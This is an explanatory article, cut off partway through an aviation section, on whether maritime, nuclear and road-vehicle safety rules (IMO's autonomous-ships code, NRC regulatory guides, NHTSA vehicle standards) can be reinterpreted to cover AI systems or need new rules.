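# Applying existing safety-critical regulation to AI systems: reinterpretation versus new rules

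## How safety regulation works and where AI strains it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or badly damage property or the environment. Ships, aircraft, nuclear reactors, road vehicles and medical devices are examples, and governments regulated them all long before AI could do any of the work. Drafters wrote those rules for crews, pilots and plant operators. Where the rules covered software at all, drafters assumed an engineer had specified its behaviour in advance. AI systems now steer, keep watch and read scans, and regulators must decide how the older rules apply to them.

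Rule 5 of the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG) shows the difficulty. It requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times, and to use whatever other means suit the conditions (*COLREG*, 2026). According to the commentary *Rule 5*, the look-out is meant to detect hazards early and to understand what they mean for the ship. Until recently that took a person on the bridge. Manufacturers now offer cameras and a neural network for the same task, though Rule 5 was not written with them in mind.

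### The parts of a safety regime

Safety regimes differ by field, but most have five parts: design rules, approval before use, licensed operators, inspection and accident investigation. In shipping, governments agree most of the rules through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. The country whose flag a ship flies then applies them.

Design rules set requirements for a ship, down to the speed at which a winch lowers a lifeboat. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, then surveys the ship and issues certificates. Seafarers need their own certificates under the 1978 STCW convention, which covers training and watchkeeping. Inspections continue while the ship is in service. For autonomous ships, IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) sets out annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, with an extra survey after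 any major modification. A software update can count as a major modification if it may affect the system's stability or security. IMO also wants these ships to store operating data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for accident investigators to reconstruct automated decisions.

A ship's look-out involves all five parts. The engineering company ABB, which sells electronic look-out systems, points out that existing conventions cover the construction of the bridge and the eyesight and hearing of the sailor on watch. An inspector can check that sailor's certificate, and an investigator can ask afterwards what the sailor saw. If a camera replaces the sailor, each of these steps needs a substitute.

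Nuclear regulation has the same parts but puts more weight on learning from accidents. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, trace the safety of today's reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, operator training, models of how plants fail, and close oversight by national regulators. Much of the regulation grew out of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At Fukushima, engineers had chosen the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency diesel generators before construction began, and both choices made the accident worse. Verma and Williams compare these choices to current decisions about AI in nuclear plants, whose consequences may also take decades to appear.

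### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment, procedure or staffing an operator must use. One example is the IMO's rule on guard rails, for which it adopted new wording in May 2026. Guard rails around exposed decks must be at least 1 m high and have at least three courses, with no more than 230 mm of open space below the lowest course and no more than 380 mm between the others, all of which a surveyor can check with a tape measure.

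A goal-based rule sets the required safety result and lets the applicant show how to reach it. The autonomous-ships code that IMO adopted at the same session requires a navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness for the purpose of ensuring safe navigation", without specifying a sensor or minimum range. Under this requirement, the code lists three "expected performances": the system should continuously monitor the information needed for safe navigation, continuously analyse the situation and predict how it will develop, and make its findings accessible. The applicant and the flag state must then agree on criteria for judging whether a particular ship meets them.

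Goal-based rules leave room for designs nobody has thought of yet. IMO's *Goal-based standards* dates shipping's change of approach to the 1990s, when the Maritime Safety Committee concluded that prescriptive rules could not cope with new ship designs. Ballantyne's *A Rail Tale* describes a similar move in New Zealand, where railways are one of many areas with goal-based safety regulation, and says the main promise of the approach is flexibility. But somebody has to produce evidence that a goal has been met and somebody else has to be able to judge it, which takes more skill than measuring a rail to check it against a prescriptive rule.

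Few rules are purely one kind or the other. Even the guard-rail rule allows the flag state to approve a lower rail where a height of 1 m would interfere with normal operation. Rule 5 sets a goal, a "proper" look-out good enough for a full appraisal of the situation, but it also specifies a means, "by sight and hearing". Most of the argument about cameras is over that phrase.

### Automation, autonomy and learned components

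Automation follows preset rules. A simple autopilot compares the ship's heading with the course the officer has set and moves the rudder according to a formula, so its designers can work out beforehand what it will do for any compass reading. Autonomy means responding to situations that nobody programmed individually. For example, when fishing boats are scattered across a ferry's route at dusk, an autonomous system has to choose a course itself. Systems on real ships fall at many points between the two.

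Regulators define autonomy a little differently. Under the IMO's autonomous-ships code, a ship's legal status as autonomous depends on whether autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces the crew in functions they would otherwise perform. More automation does not by itself make a ship autonomous. Equipment is "autonomous" if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions. These actions include acquiring and analysing information as well as acting on it, so a look-out system could count as autonomous even if it never moves the rudder.

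The definition applies regardless of how the software was made, but how it was made matters a great deal for checking its safety. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit instructions. ABB's *Change the way you look* describes one for look-out duty, a convolutional neural network. This kind of program slides many small numerical filters across an image to map where certain patterns occur, then filters those maps in turn. People label the objects in example images, and a training procedure adjusts the filters' many values until the network's output comes close to the labels, so no one writes an instruction that defines what a ship looks like. ABB's engineers collected and annotated tens of thousands of images for this training, from ships and from shore, in different places and conditions.

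Training data partly determines how an AI system behaves, as a programmer's instructions do in other software. VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, set up cameras at the Harmaja pilot station from late February to late March 2023 to help draw up requirements for an electronic look-out. It ran two models of the same type of detector, one with standard training and one with custom training. A rule that covered only "the camera system" would treat the two as the same equipment, although they may not detect the same boats.

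Autonomy and learning can occur separately. A collision-avoidance program might choose manoeuvres using hand-written rules, while a learned detector might only sound an alarm for the officer of the watch.

### Two assumptions under strain

Older safety rules assume that a competent human is at the controls. The IMO acknowledges in the preamble to its code that governments developed the existing instruments on the basis that a ship would carry at least a minimum crew. Verma and Williams note that specialists have long regarded workers in nuclear plants as an essential safety system. A person on watch can fill gaps in the rules. For example, a sailor who sees an unlit boat can work out that it is drifting, call the master and sound the horn without a convention having to list those steps.

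Because ships always had a human look-out, nobody had to quantify how well the job must be done. ABB's *Electronic lookout function for increased ship safety* reports that current rules set no quantitative minimum for a human look-out's performance. There are standards for a sailor's eyesight, but none for how early the sailor must notice a small boat ahead. A manufacturer therefore has no official figure to use in showing that a camera performs as well as a person.

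The other assumption is that an engineer can check software against a written specification. For conventional programs, this is laborious but straightforward. If the specification requires an alarm when the ship strays more than a set distance from its planned route, a reviewer can find the instructions that raise the alarm, follow their logic and test them on either side of the limit. A specification for a neural network can still require it to detect small craft at a stated distance, but no identifiable group of instructions performs the detection, so the reviewer has to test the system on sample images. A good score is some evidence of how the system will perform on similar scenes, but little evidence of how it will perform in low sun on wet ice if neither the training images nor the test images included those conditions.

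Formal verification, proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, can help with some AI systems. Verma and Williams caution that the methods have limits and may not suit some nuclear applications, so operators often rely on people to check that such a system performs properly. But one reason for installing the software may be to employ fewer people. Verma and Williams also warn that AI may erode the skills of the staff who remain.

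### The range of responses

Before choosing a response, a regulator may do a gap analysis, which identifies existing provisions that block AI, fail to cover it or need clarifying. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Regulation and reports about maritime technology* describes the International Maritime Organization's version, the Regulatory Scoping Exercise, as an attempt to establish which rules can accommodate autonomy and which need to change. The options then range from leaving the existing text unchanged to passing a new statute.

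Reinterpretation changes the least, because the authority keeps the existing rule and reads its words in a new way. MySailing's *COLREGS* suggests that "seeing" and "hearing" could include detection by suitable cameras and microphones, so that a ship with an unmanned bridge could comply with Rule 5 as it stands. This reading is open to dispute. MarineLink reports that American courts have accepted only observation with the human eye when deciding whether two vessels are "in sight" of each other, which is a separate test elsewhere in the regulations.

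An authority that doubts the new reading can still approve a particular arrangement through equivalence or an exemption. Equivalence is official acceptance of a different arrangement because it is at least as safe as the one the rule requires. Here the flag state would agree that Rule 5 calls for a person but accept the cameras as equivalent, if it has the legal power to do so. That requires a comparison like the one Denmark commissioned, *Outlook for Navigation* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2018), which examined whether sensors and algorithms could match the reliability and safety of the average human look-out, with the aim of leaving the bridge temporarily unattended. An exemption is official permission not to meet the rule, usually with conditions and limits. The flag state might excuse a ship from posting a look-out on one quiet route in daylight without finding that the cameras are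 as good as a sailor.

An amendment changes the rule for everyone. ABB would like to amend the look-out requirement by replacing its descriptions of a sailor's senses with a functional description and minimum levels of information input, which would make it a goal-based rule. International amendments are slow even when nobody objects. For example, IMO adopted the new guard-rail text on 21 May 2026, and governments have until 1 July 2027 to object. The text enters into force on 1 January 2028 and covers only ships whose construction starts on or after that date.

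A supplementary instrument adds provisions for the new technology without changing the existing text, as the IMO's code for autonomous ships does. A new law is the biggest change, and it may regulate the technology itself, whatever machine it is used in. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. For a ship's look-out, a supplementary code would set out what an electronic look-out must achieve, while a general AI law might impose duties on the company that trained the neural network.

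Regulators often combine these responses. For example, the approval process in the IMO's code for autonomous ships follows the main principles of its existing guidelines on alternatives and equivalents. If a ship meets the requirements of SOLAS, the main safety convention, through the code, its SOLAS certificates should record the resulting exemptions or equivalent arrangements.

### Why the choice matters, and where regulators stand in late 2026

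The responses differ in speed and legal certainty. An authority can announce a new reading of a rule in a day, while the guard-rail amendment needs more than nineteen months to take effect. But a shipowner who relies on a generous reading to take the sailor off the bridge may not learn whether that reading is valid until a court rules on a collision.

Consistency is a particular worry in international trades. Under the autonomous-ships code, a ship's certificate lapses when the ship moves to another country's flag, and the new flag state must satisfy itself again that the ship meets the requirements. Safety could suffer from a lax approval, which might allow a lookout camera that misses small boats, or from a strict refusal, which might keep out a camera that would have done better than a tired sailor. IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)* adds environmental impact, cost to the industry and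 the effect on personnel to what the agency has to balance.

IMO's non-mandatory code for cargo ships took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan a phase of gathering experience with the code. Work on a mandatory version is due to follow in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Equipment approvals are already under way. In April 2026 the supplier Orca AI announced, in The Maritime Executive's *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception* (2026), that the Japanese classification society ClassNK had qualified its look-out technology. The system uses three units with colour and thermal cameras to cover the full horizon and sends what it detects to an autonomous navigation system.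 ClassNK's decision concerns technical performance and does not settle what Rule 5 means.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is at an earlier stage. It published a strategic plan for AI in September 2025, and a year later it held a public workshop on its own use of AI and on the regulatory and technical questions that AI raises across the nuclear sector. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the new term refers to the same technologies as before, so an "SI-enabled" plant monitor in NRC documents is an ordinary AI system.

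## Checking a rulebook clause by clause

The two fullest gap analyses are IMO's Regulatory Scoping Exercise of its safety treaties (2018–2021) and the NRC's review of nuclear regulation, which began in 2023. They used similar methods, but IMO decided it would probably need a new instrument for autonomous ships, while the NRC was mostly satisfied with its existing rules.

### IMO's scoping exercise

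The Maritime Safety Committee's review covered SOLAS, COLREG and STCW, along with treaties on load lines, tonnage, containers, and search and rescue. Member governments volunteered to lead reviews of particular treaties, and others commented on their findings. IMO's Legal and Facilitation Committees reviewed their own treaties separately.

Reviewers first needed an agreed definition of an autonomous ship, so the committee defined four degrees of autonomy. At degree one, the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board operate it and stand ready to take control. At degree two, people operate the ship remotely, but seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, people operate the ship remotely and nobody is on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

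The scale combines whether a crew is on board, which changes between degrees two and three, with whether people or software make the decisions, which changes between degrees three and four. The definition of degree four does not specify whether anyone is on board, so a ship with a full crew and software that sets its course has no obvious place on the scale. IMO also accepted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

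In the first step, reviewers put each provision into one of four classes for each degree of autonomy. Class A provisions apply to autonomous ships and prevent them from operating. Class B provisions apply but do not prevent operation, and they need no action. Class C provisions apply and do not prevent operation, but they may need amendment or clarification, or may contain gaps. Class D provisions do not apply to autonomous ships.

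In the second step, reviewers chose a remedy. Option I was to use the equivalences a treaty already allows or to develop an interpretation of its wording. Option II was to amend the treaty, option III was to write a new instrument, and option IV was none of these. Reviewers could combine the first three. They had to consider the available technology, the way ships operate and the role of people.

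### One steering rule through both steps

Regulation 24 in chapter V of SOLAS is a useful test case because it already covers automatic steering. When a ship uses automatic steering in heavy traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous situations, the crew must be able to return to manual steering immediately, and the officer of the watch must have a qualified helmsperson available without delay. A responsible officer must carry out or supervise the changeover, and someone must test the manual steering after prolonged use of the automatic system.

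On a plain reading of IMO's definitions, this regulation would fall into class B for a degree-one ship, since the officer and the helmsperson are both on board. Class C seems to fit a degree-two ship, because the person steering may be in an office ashore while a qualified seafarer is asleep in a cabin, and the text does not make clear which of them is the officer of the watch.

Two governments could reasonably classify degree three differently. A strict reviewer would say that a helmsperson in another country is not available without delay, and would choose class A. A more lenient reviewer might accept an operator ashore with a working data link, choose class C and note that the regulation does not cover failure of the link. At degree four, if nobody on the ship or ashore stands ready to steer, the regulation prevents the operation, so class A is the natural choice.

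The reviewer would next look for a remedy at degree three. Under option I, a flag state could read "helmsperson" to include the operator ashore, or accept the remote steering system as equivalent. This is quick, but each flag state would have to decide what should happen when the link fails. Under option II, IMO could amend the regulation to require that a qualified person can take control within a stated time, wherever that person is. The drafters would need to avoid loosening the rule for ordinary ships. Under option III, IMO would leave regulation 24 alone and cover takeover, link failure and the operator's qualifications in a separate code.

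A reviewer who looked only at regulation 24 would have little reason to choose option III, because amending one regulation is much less work than writing a code. The argument for a code depends on how many other provisions have the same problem.

### Why IMO preferred one new instrument

IMO's reviewers identified eleven gaps or themes that recurred across the treaties. Three were about definitions: the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person"; whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer; and the terminology of autonomous ships in general. Three concerned work that people are expected to do under the treaties: manual operations and responses to bridge alarms; actions such as firefighting and maintenance; and watchkeeping. Two more were the certificates and manuals a ship must carry and the information that must be available on board for safe operation.

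The remaining three were requirements for remote control stations, connectivity and cybersecurity, and search and rescue. Search and rescue is on the list because a ship's master has a duty to help people in distress at sea, and an uncrewed ship has no one aboard to pull survivors out of the water.

If IMO had amended each treaty separately, the same word could have ended up with several meanings. A remote operator might have counted as a seafarer under STCW but not as a member of the crew under SOLAS. IMO was also concerned that piecemeal changes would cause confusion about how the existing rules apply to conventional ships. It therefore preferred a single goal-based instrument. In 2021 it suggested that this could be a code with goals, functional requirements and corresponding regulations, suitable for all four degrees of autonomy, and invited governments to propose a way forward.

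This work led to the non-mandatory code of May 2026, five years after the review ended. The remedies are less separate than their numbering suggests. Ships under the code still rely on exemptions and equivalents from SOLAS, so for now option III depends partly on option I.

### The NRC's review of its guides

The NRC assigned its review to the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a non-profit contractor in Texas. According to the NRC, the work began in June 2023 and led to an October 2024 report that examined the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. A regulatory guide describes methods the NRC's staff will accept for meeting a regulation. It is not binding, so a plant operator can propose another method.

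According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, SwRI started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, reviewers asked whether AI could be used within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether the guide gave adequate help in evaluating it. They then used the potential gaps they found to look for conflicts in the regulations.

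The reviewers found potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | What SwRI found |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides imply that an operator or technician acts, where AI could act without human intervention |
| Special computations | AI could support some calculations, but the guidance is generally insufficient for evaluating them |
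| Preoperational and initial testing | AI systems may need extra tests, including tests of malfunction, fail-safe design and cybersecurity |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Control-room guidance protects people, and might need to concentrate on equipment if AI takes over their work |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides imply that people carry out routine checks |
| Software for safety-related applications | Existing guides are adequate for AI, but may need a complement |
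| Radiation safety support | Guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear which controls operators should train on, and whether AI systems need handover switches |

Periodic testing is the largest category of gaps. Like the implied manual actions, most of these gaps come from verbs whose human subject is implied but not stated. If a guide describes a technician checking a sensor and recording the reading, software that does both may achieve the same result but still fall outside the described method.

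SwRI found fewer obstacles in the regulations. Most of them require an action without specifying that a human perform it, and most don't prescribe a method of calculation. The exceptions are the rules on the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water to the reactor if normal cooling fails, and on fracture toughness, a material's resistance to crack growth. These rules require physics-based models with particular attributes. Accurate predictions alone would not qualify a neural network trained on past data.

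SwRI considered the existing guides adequate for safety software, which looks generous because the assumption that engineers can check software against a written specification is weakest for learned components. But SwRI qualified this verdict, noting that machine learning depends on having enough good data from a representative range of plant conditions, and that any such system may produce anomalous outputs. Its report therefore called for designs that detect inputs very different from the training data, recognise anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading.

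*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists SwRI's six recommendations, which reflect these concerns. Four were for new guidance on data quality, systematic testing and documentation that covers rare events, building fail-safe design and detection into safety systems, and testing and documenting computations and predictions. The other two were for the NRC to examine the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot programme to evaluate AI that the nuclear industry is likely to use.

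### Nine ways to fill the gaps

An NRC working group then considered what kind of document should contain the guidance. Matt Dennis, the agency's senior data scientist, presented its conclusions in September 2025. The group had discussed nine options, and it preferred five of them:

- a NUREG, one of the NRC's formal technical reports
- a research information letter, which passes research results to the staff who need them
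- interim staff guidance, for use until the agency settles on something more permanent
- a desk guide for staff
- a single regulatory guide covering AI in every area.

The group considered four options less desirable: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards for AI, changing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking. Dennis attributes this to the AI uses then known and the maturity of the technology in the nuclear sector. SwRI had already reported that no AI standard was widely accepted, and that the existing ones dealt with subjects such as ethics and transparency in terms that were hard to turn into practical guidance.

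The group recommended that each technical area use the type of document that suits it, since a desk guide might help an inspector but would be little use to someone writing a cybersecurity plan. Work would start in areas where AI was likely to affect regulated activities soon, such as online monitoring of equipment, and other areas could learn from the results. The staff also planned a research information letter on a tabletop exercise with two national laboratories. The letter would set out ways to evaluate several uses of AI. The staff asked companies whether they would rather have guidance from the NRC or lead the work themselves.

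The NRC has kept to this approach in 2026. On its page about preparing the nuclear industry for AI, which the agency now calls "SI", it describes the framework as "generally sufficient" and says clarification or guidance may help in targeted areas. The NRC listed progress on AI regulatory considerations and its "regulatory readiness plans" in the programme for its September workshop. It is also working with French and German nuclear safety organisations on a framework for evaluating language-processing software in nuclear oversight. The American part applies such software to the reports that plants submit after events, and experts make the final judgement.

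Critics of this approach object that the NRC has no rules written specifically for AI. The NRC replies that it evaluates AI tools within the activities it already regulates, rather than regulating AI as a standalone technology. This reply has some merit, because a digital control system in a reactor has to meet the requirements for control systems whether or not it contains a neural network, so it is regulated even without an AI rule.

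But the reply does not help an applicant judge how much evidence about a neural network is enough. Dennis acknowledges in the presentation that, without guidance, both applicants and evaluators find it difficult to judge whether a submission is complete. For now, the staff rely on early discussion, through pre-application meetings and exchanges of draft reports, and on the agency's past evaluations of machine learning. That may work well for a handful of applications, but it is less helpful to a company still deciding whether to apply, and it makes consistency depend heavily on which staff attend the meetings. The stronger criticism is therefore that guidance is missing, and the NRC's working group largely agreed.

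### Why the answers differed

The assumptions behind the reviews explain part of the difference. For degrees three and four, IMO's reviewers had to imagine a ship without a crew. SwRI asked about using AI within the scope of an existing guide, which mostly meant a plant with its staff still in place. But when SwRI examined the habitability of control rooms, it considered operation up to full autonomy and found the kind of gap IMO kept finding. The guidance covered clean air and low radiation for people who might no longer be in the room. Empty workplaces cause problems for nuclear rules too, but they were only a small part of SwRI's review, while they were the main subject of IMO's.

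Wording matters independently of these assumptions. Regulation 24 names an officer and a helmsperson, whereas most NRC regulations only require that the action be completed. A rule that names a person or a method can exclude even a cautious use of AI, while a rule that names neither may allow a bold one. In the radiation-safety category, a program that tracks regulations and drafts reports is a much smaller change than an unmanned ship, but it can still conflict with the NRC's requirements if it takes over tasks reserved for certified professionals. A neural network that only calculates how a cooling system would perform can also conflict with NRC requirements.

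The uses each regulator had in mind probably affected the overall verdict most. The IMO was preparing for ships that sail without people, while American nuclear plants have so far adopted AI mainly to help their existing staff. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to integrate AI into their operations this year and that most did. One of the products is a virtual assistant that the California company Atomic Canyon launched in August.

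An assistant of this kind is more like a degree-one ship than an unmanned one, and regulation 24 needs no change at degree one. If IMO had considered only degree one, it might have reached a conclusion much closer to the NRC's. Conversely, a proposal to let software run a reactor alone would conflict with NRC regulations, which have long reserved a reactor's controls for licensed human operators.

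Gaps are also harder for IMO to fix than for the NRC. IMO reviewed binding treaties, which many governments have to agree to change, while most of the NRC's gaps were in guides that its own staff can supplement. It is easier to call a framework sufficient when its gaps are in non-binding documents.

After checking the rules clause by clause, neither review favored revising them one by one. SwRI thought that new guides on cross-cutting issues would be more practical than adding statements about AI to the old ones, and the NRC's working group put one-by-one revision among the less desirable options. IMO's own clause-by-clause check had led it to reject treaty-by-treaty amendment for much the same reason.

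### What a clause-by-clause review can miss

Gap analysis is good at finding wording that blocks the use of AI. It can also save a regulator from writing unnecessary rules, as the NRC's review did by showing that most of its regulations did not specify who or what must act. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis described the regulations as "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI. Most of the evidence for that judgment comes from the review.

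IMO's class A contains every provision that prevents an autonomous ship from operating, however easy it is to fix, so the list does not show which obstacles matter most. A University of Strathclyde study of short-sea shipping, which carries cargo along coasts and between nearby ports, sorts the gaps by both severity and remedy. Severity does not determine the remedy. For example, a requirement to keep paper certificates on board might stop an unmanned ship from sailing legally, but a flag state could solve the problem by accepting electronic copies. Uncertainty about who is in charge after a data link fails might not breach any existing provision, but could still need a new rule.

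Missing subjects are harder to find than awkward wording because there is no clause for a reviewer to mark. Maritime drafters in the 1970s, for example, had no reason to write about training data. IMO's class C let reviewers note that a provision might contain gaps, and SwRI asked whether each guide gave adequate help with evaluating AI, but both methods depend on the rulebook already covering a related subject. SwRI also started its search for conflicts in the regulations from problems in the guides, so it could more easily have overlooked a conflict that didn't show up in a guide.

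Legal compatibility is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a regulation requires a plant to check a pump every month but doesn't say that a person must do it. A reviewer would find no conflict with using software, but the regulation's text can't show whether the software would detect an unusual vibration that was absent from its training data. "Generally sufficient" describes how far the NRC's framework can accommodate AI, so it should not reassure anyone about the safety of a particular product.

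The findings will also become outdated as the rules change, and the NRC is now rewriting much of the text that SwRI reviewed. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal that may be the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, in *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, counts eight proposals with comment periods in July and August 2026 and says the agency has nearly finished proposing the wholesale revision that Executive Order 14300 called for. If the final rules add or remove references to people or methods, the NRC will need to repeat the comparison with AI for those provisions.

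## Reading old words to cover machines

When a gap analysis finds a word that seems to exclude AI, the easiest remedy is to reinterpret the word. Lawyers start with the word and any official definition of it, ask what the rule is for, and propose a reading that serves the same purpose with a machine in the human's place. Someone with the authority to adopt that reading must then do so. The reading must also fit the rest of the text, and many promising ones fail because a nearby clause mentions a hand, a foot or a seat.

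Who can interpret a rule depends on the kind of rule. A US agency may interpret regulations it wrote, but since the Supreme Court decided *Kisor v. Wilkie* in 2019, courts defer to the agency's reading only if the text is genuinely ambiguous. Treaties usually have no official interpreter. Each state interprets the text for itself, based on its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and one state's broad reading does not bind another.

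### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015, Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, how federal vehicle standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks compliance by testing, so Google needed to know what it would be certifying. NHTSA (2016) replied twelve weeks later.

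The main difficulty was the word "driver", which the regulations define as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". Nobody in Google's car could fit that description. Google suggested either treating "driver" as meaningless, so that provisions using the word would not apply, or taking it to mean the self-driving system. For some provisions, it wanted "driver" to mean whoever sat in the left front seat.

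NHTSA chose the self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This is a bold reading of a definition that begins with "the occupant", and NHTSA defended it by treating control of the steering as the definition's real focus. It also said it would consider amending the definition.

In the letter, NHTSA was much more cautious about what followed from this reading. It explained that an interpretation can clarify a term but cannot make a substantive change or contradict clear language. Calling the software the driver also did not settle whether Google could show that the software met a standard written for a human, or whether NHTSA could check.

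The answers for particular standards therefore varied widely. The table gives some of them, with the steps NHTSA has taken since.

| Standard and requirement | Answer in 2016 | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| 110: tyre information on the driver's side | Accepted: by custom, this is the left side | April 2026 proposal to put this in the text |
| 102: gear position displayed in view of the driver | The software is the driver, but NHTSA cannot verify compliance | March 2026 proposal to drop the display for cars without manual controls |
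| 111: mirrors and rear image for the driver | The software may receive the information, but no test exists | NHTSA has announced an update |
| 126: stability control, tested by steering-wheel angle | Google cannot certify a car that has no wheel | NHTSA has announced an update |
| 108: headlamp switch worked by the driver's hand or foot | The plain words rule it out | October 2026 proposal on lighting |
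| 135: brakes worked by a foot control | The plain words rule it out | June 2026 proposal to limit the rule to cars with manual controls |

The brake standard shows the limits of interpretation most clearly. NHTSA agreed that the software could count as the driver for this standard, and it understood Google's claim that the car would stop as well as the standard required. But the standard requires service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control", and software cannot operate a control by foot. Google would need a change to the rule, or an exemption in the meantime.

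A small difference in wording could change the result. Standard 114, on theft and rollaway, requires "the service brake to be depressed" before the car can leave park. NHTSA agreed that this wording did not necessarily require a human foot, but it wanted more information about how the software would apply the brake.

Reinterpretation worked best where "driver" only indicated a location in the vehicle. Google's second list contained 30 provisions, and in ten of them NHTSA accepted that the driver's side, seat or door could, by custom, mean the left side or the front left seat. These provisions covered matters such as which roof pillar counts as the A-pillar, where safety did not depend on whether a person was driving.

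In other cases, the reading threatened to remove protection from people. Standard 208 requires a seat-belt warning at the driver's position. If the driver is software, that warning seems to serve no purpose, even though an unbelted passenger may be sitting there. NHTSA declined to call the requirement unnecessary and recommended a warning for every occupied seat, but it could not impose one by letter.

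There was also a gap not visible in any single standard. In the United States, federal standards govern the vehicle, while the states test and license human drivers. NHTSA classed the self-driving system as an item of motor vehicle equipment, which put it under federal law. In its letter, the agency identified the system as the driver, but federal law had no standard for how well it should drive, so nothing took the place of the driving test.

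### From reading to rewriting

NHTSA's next large step, *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), amended the text of the crash-protection standards. Their references to the "driver's seat" and "steering wheel" meant little in a car that had neither. Where possible, the amendments gave the left front occupant of such a car the protection already required for the right front passenger. They also excluded goods-only vehicles from two windscreen standards, because they would have no occupants to protect.

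The 2022 rule defined "manually operated driving controls" as controls that an occupant can use for sustained steering or to control speed, whether or not anyone is using them. This gave later drafters an easier question than who the driver is, because an inspector can look inside a car and see whether it has such controls. A car that can drive itself but has a steering wheel and pedals must still meet the rules written for human drivers.

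In September 2025 NHTSA announced three rulemakings built on this distinction, covering gear displays, windscreen systems and lighting, according to the National Law Review's *NHTSA Adds Three Rulemakings That Will Impact Automated Vehicles* (2025). The first proposals followed in March 2026. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA reasons that the gear display exists to stop a human from choosing the wrong gear or mistaking the one the car is in, so it sees no safety need for the display in a car without a human driver. A companion proposal applies the same reasoning to wipers and defrosters.

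NHTSA did not propose changing the foot-brake requirement until 26 June 2026, more than ten years after the letter. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the proposal would keep the pedal requirement only for vehicles with manual controls. In other vehicles, onboard systems would have to activate the brakes without relying on an external command. The required stopping distances would stay the same.

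The proposal would also make the brake warning light visible from every seat, because NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the information to decide whether to use the car. The 2016 reading, under which the warning had to be visible to the software, could not do this.

Sidley points out that NHTSA takes no position on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, or how the car should respond. The amended standard also would not test whether the software brakes at the right moment. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes work on separate performance standards for automated driving, including a three-year, $5 million research partnership, so such a test is still some way off.

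In October NHTSA drafted new lighting rules. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the draft would cover cars without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab. It would also allow, but not require, cyan lamps that show when the automated system is driving. The old wording still applies until the agency adopts final rules.

### Look-out and good seamanship

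The collision regulations at sea are harder to reinterpret because they coordinate ships under many flags. But Rule 5 places the duty to keep a look-out on "every vessel", without naming a sailor, and its purpose, a full appraisal of the situation, also favours counting cameras and microphones as "sight and hearing".

But the rule requires a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The words "as well as" suggest that the drafters distinguished sight and hearing from instruments such as radar. If a camera is an instrument, it adds to the human look-out and does not replace it. Anyone who counts a camera as sight has to explain why radar isn't sight too.

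The phrase "in sight of one another" is even less flexible. Rule 3 limits it to cases where one vessel "can be observed visually" from the other, and the manoeuvring rules that apply depend on whether two vessels meet this test. Suppose two ships approach each other in fog, and one has a thermal camera that detects the other. If its software treats this as visual observation, it may apply the crossing rule, under which one ship gives way and the other keeps its course and speed. The crew of the other ship see only a radar echo and apply Rule 19, the rule for restricted visibility, which doesn't assign these roles. The software and the crew could then each wrongly predict what the other ship will do, even though both readings of the rules are defensible.

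Rule 2 holds owners, masters and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by the "ordinary practice of seamen". This wording doesn't exclude software, because a court can ask whether an automated ship took the precautions a competent sailor would have taken. But it is hard to prove in advance that the software complies, since ordinary practice comes from experience and past cases, and Rule 2 also calls for departing from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

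### See and avoid

Aviation has a similar rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each person operating an aircraft to keep watch, when the weather permits, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". The rule covers both the result, avoiding a collision, and the means, seeing the other aircraft. The operator of an uncrewed aircraft is on the ground, and an onboard radar or camera may detect traffic that the operator cannot see.

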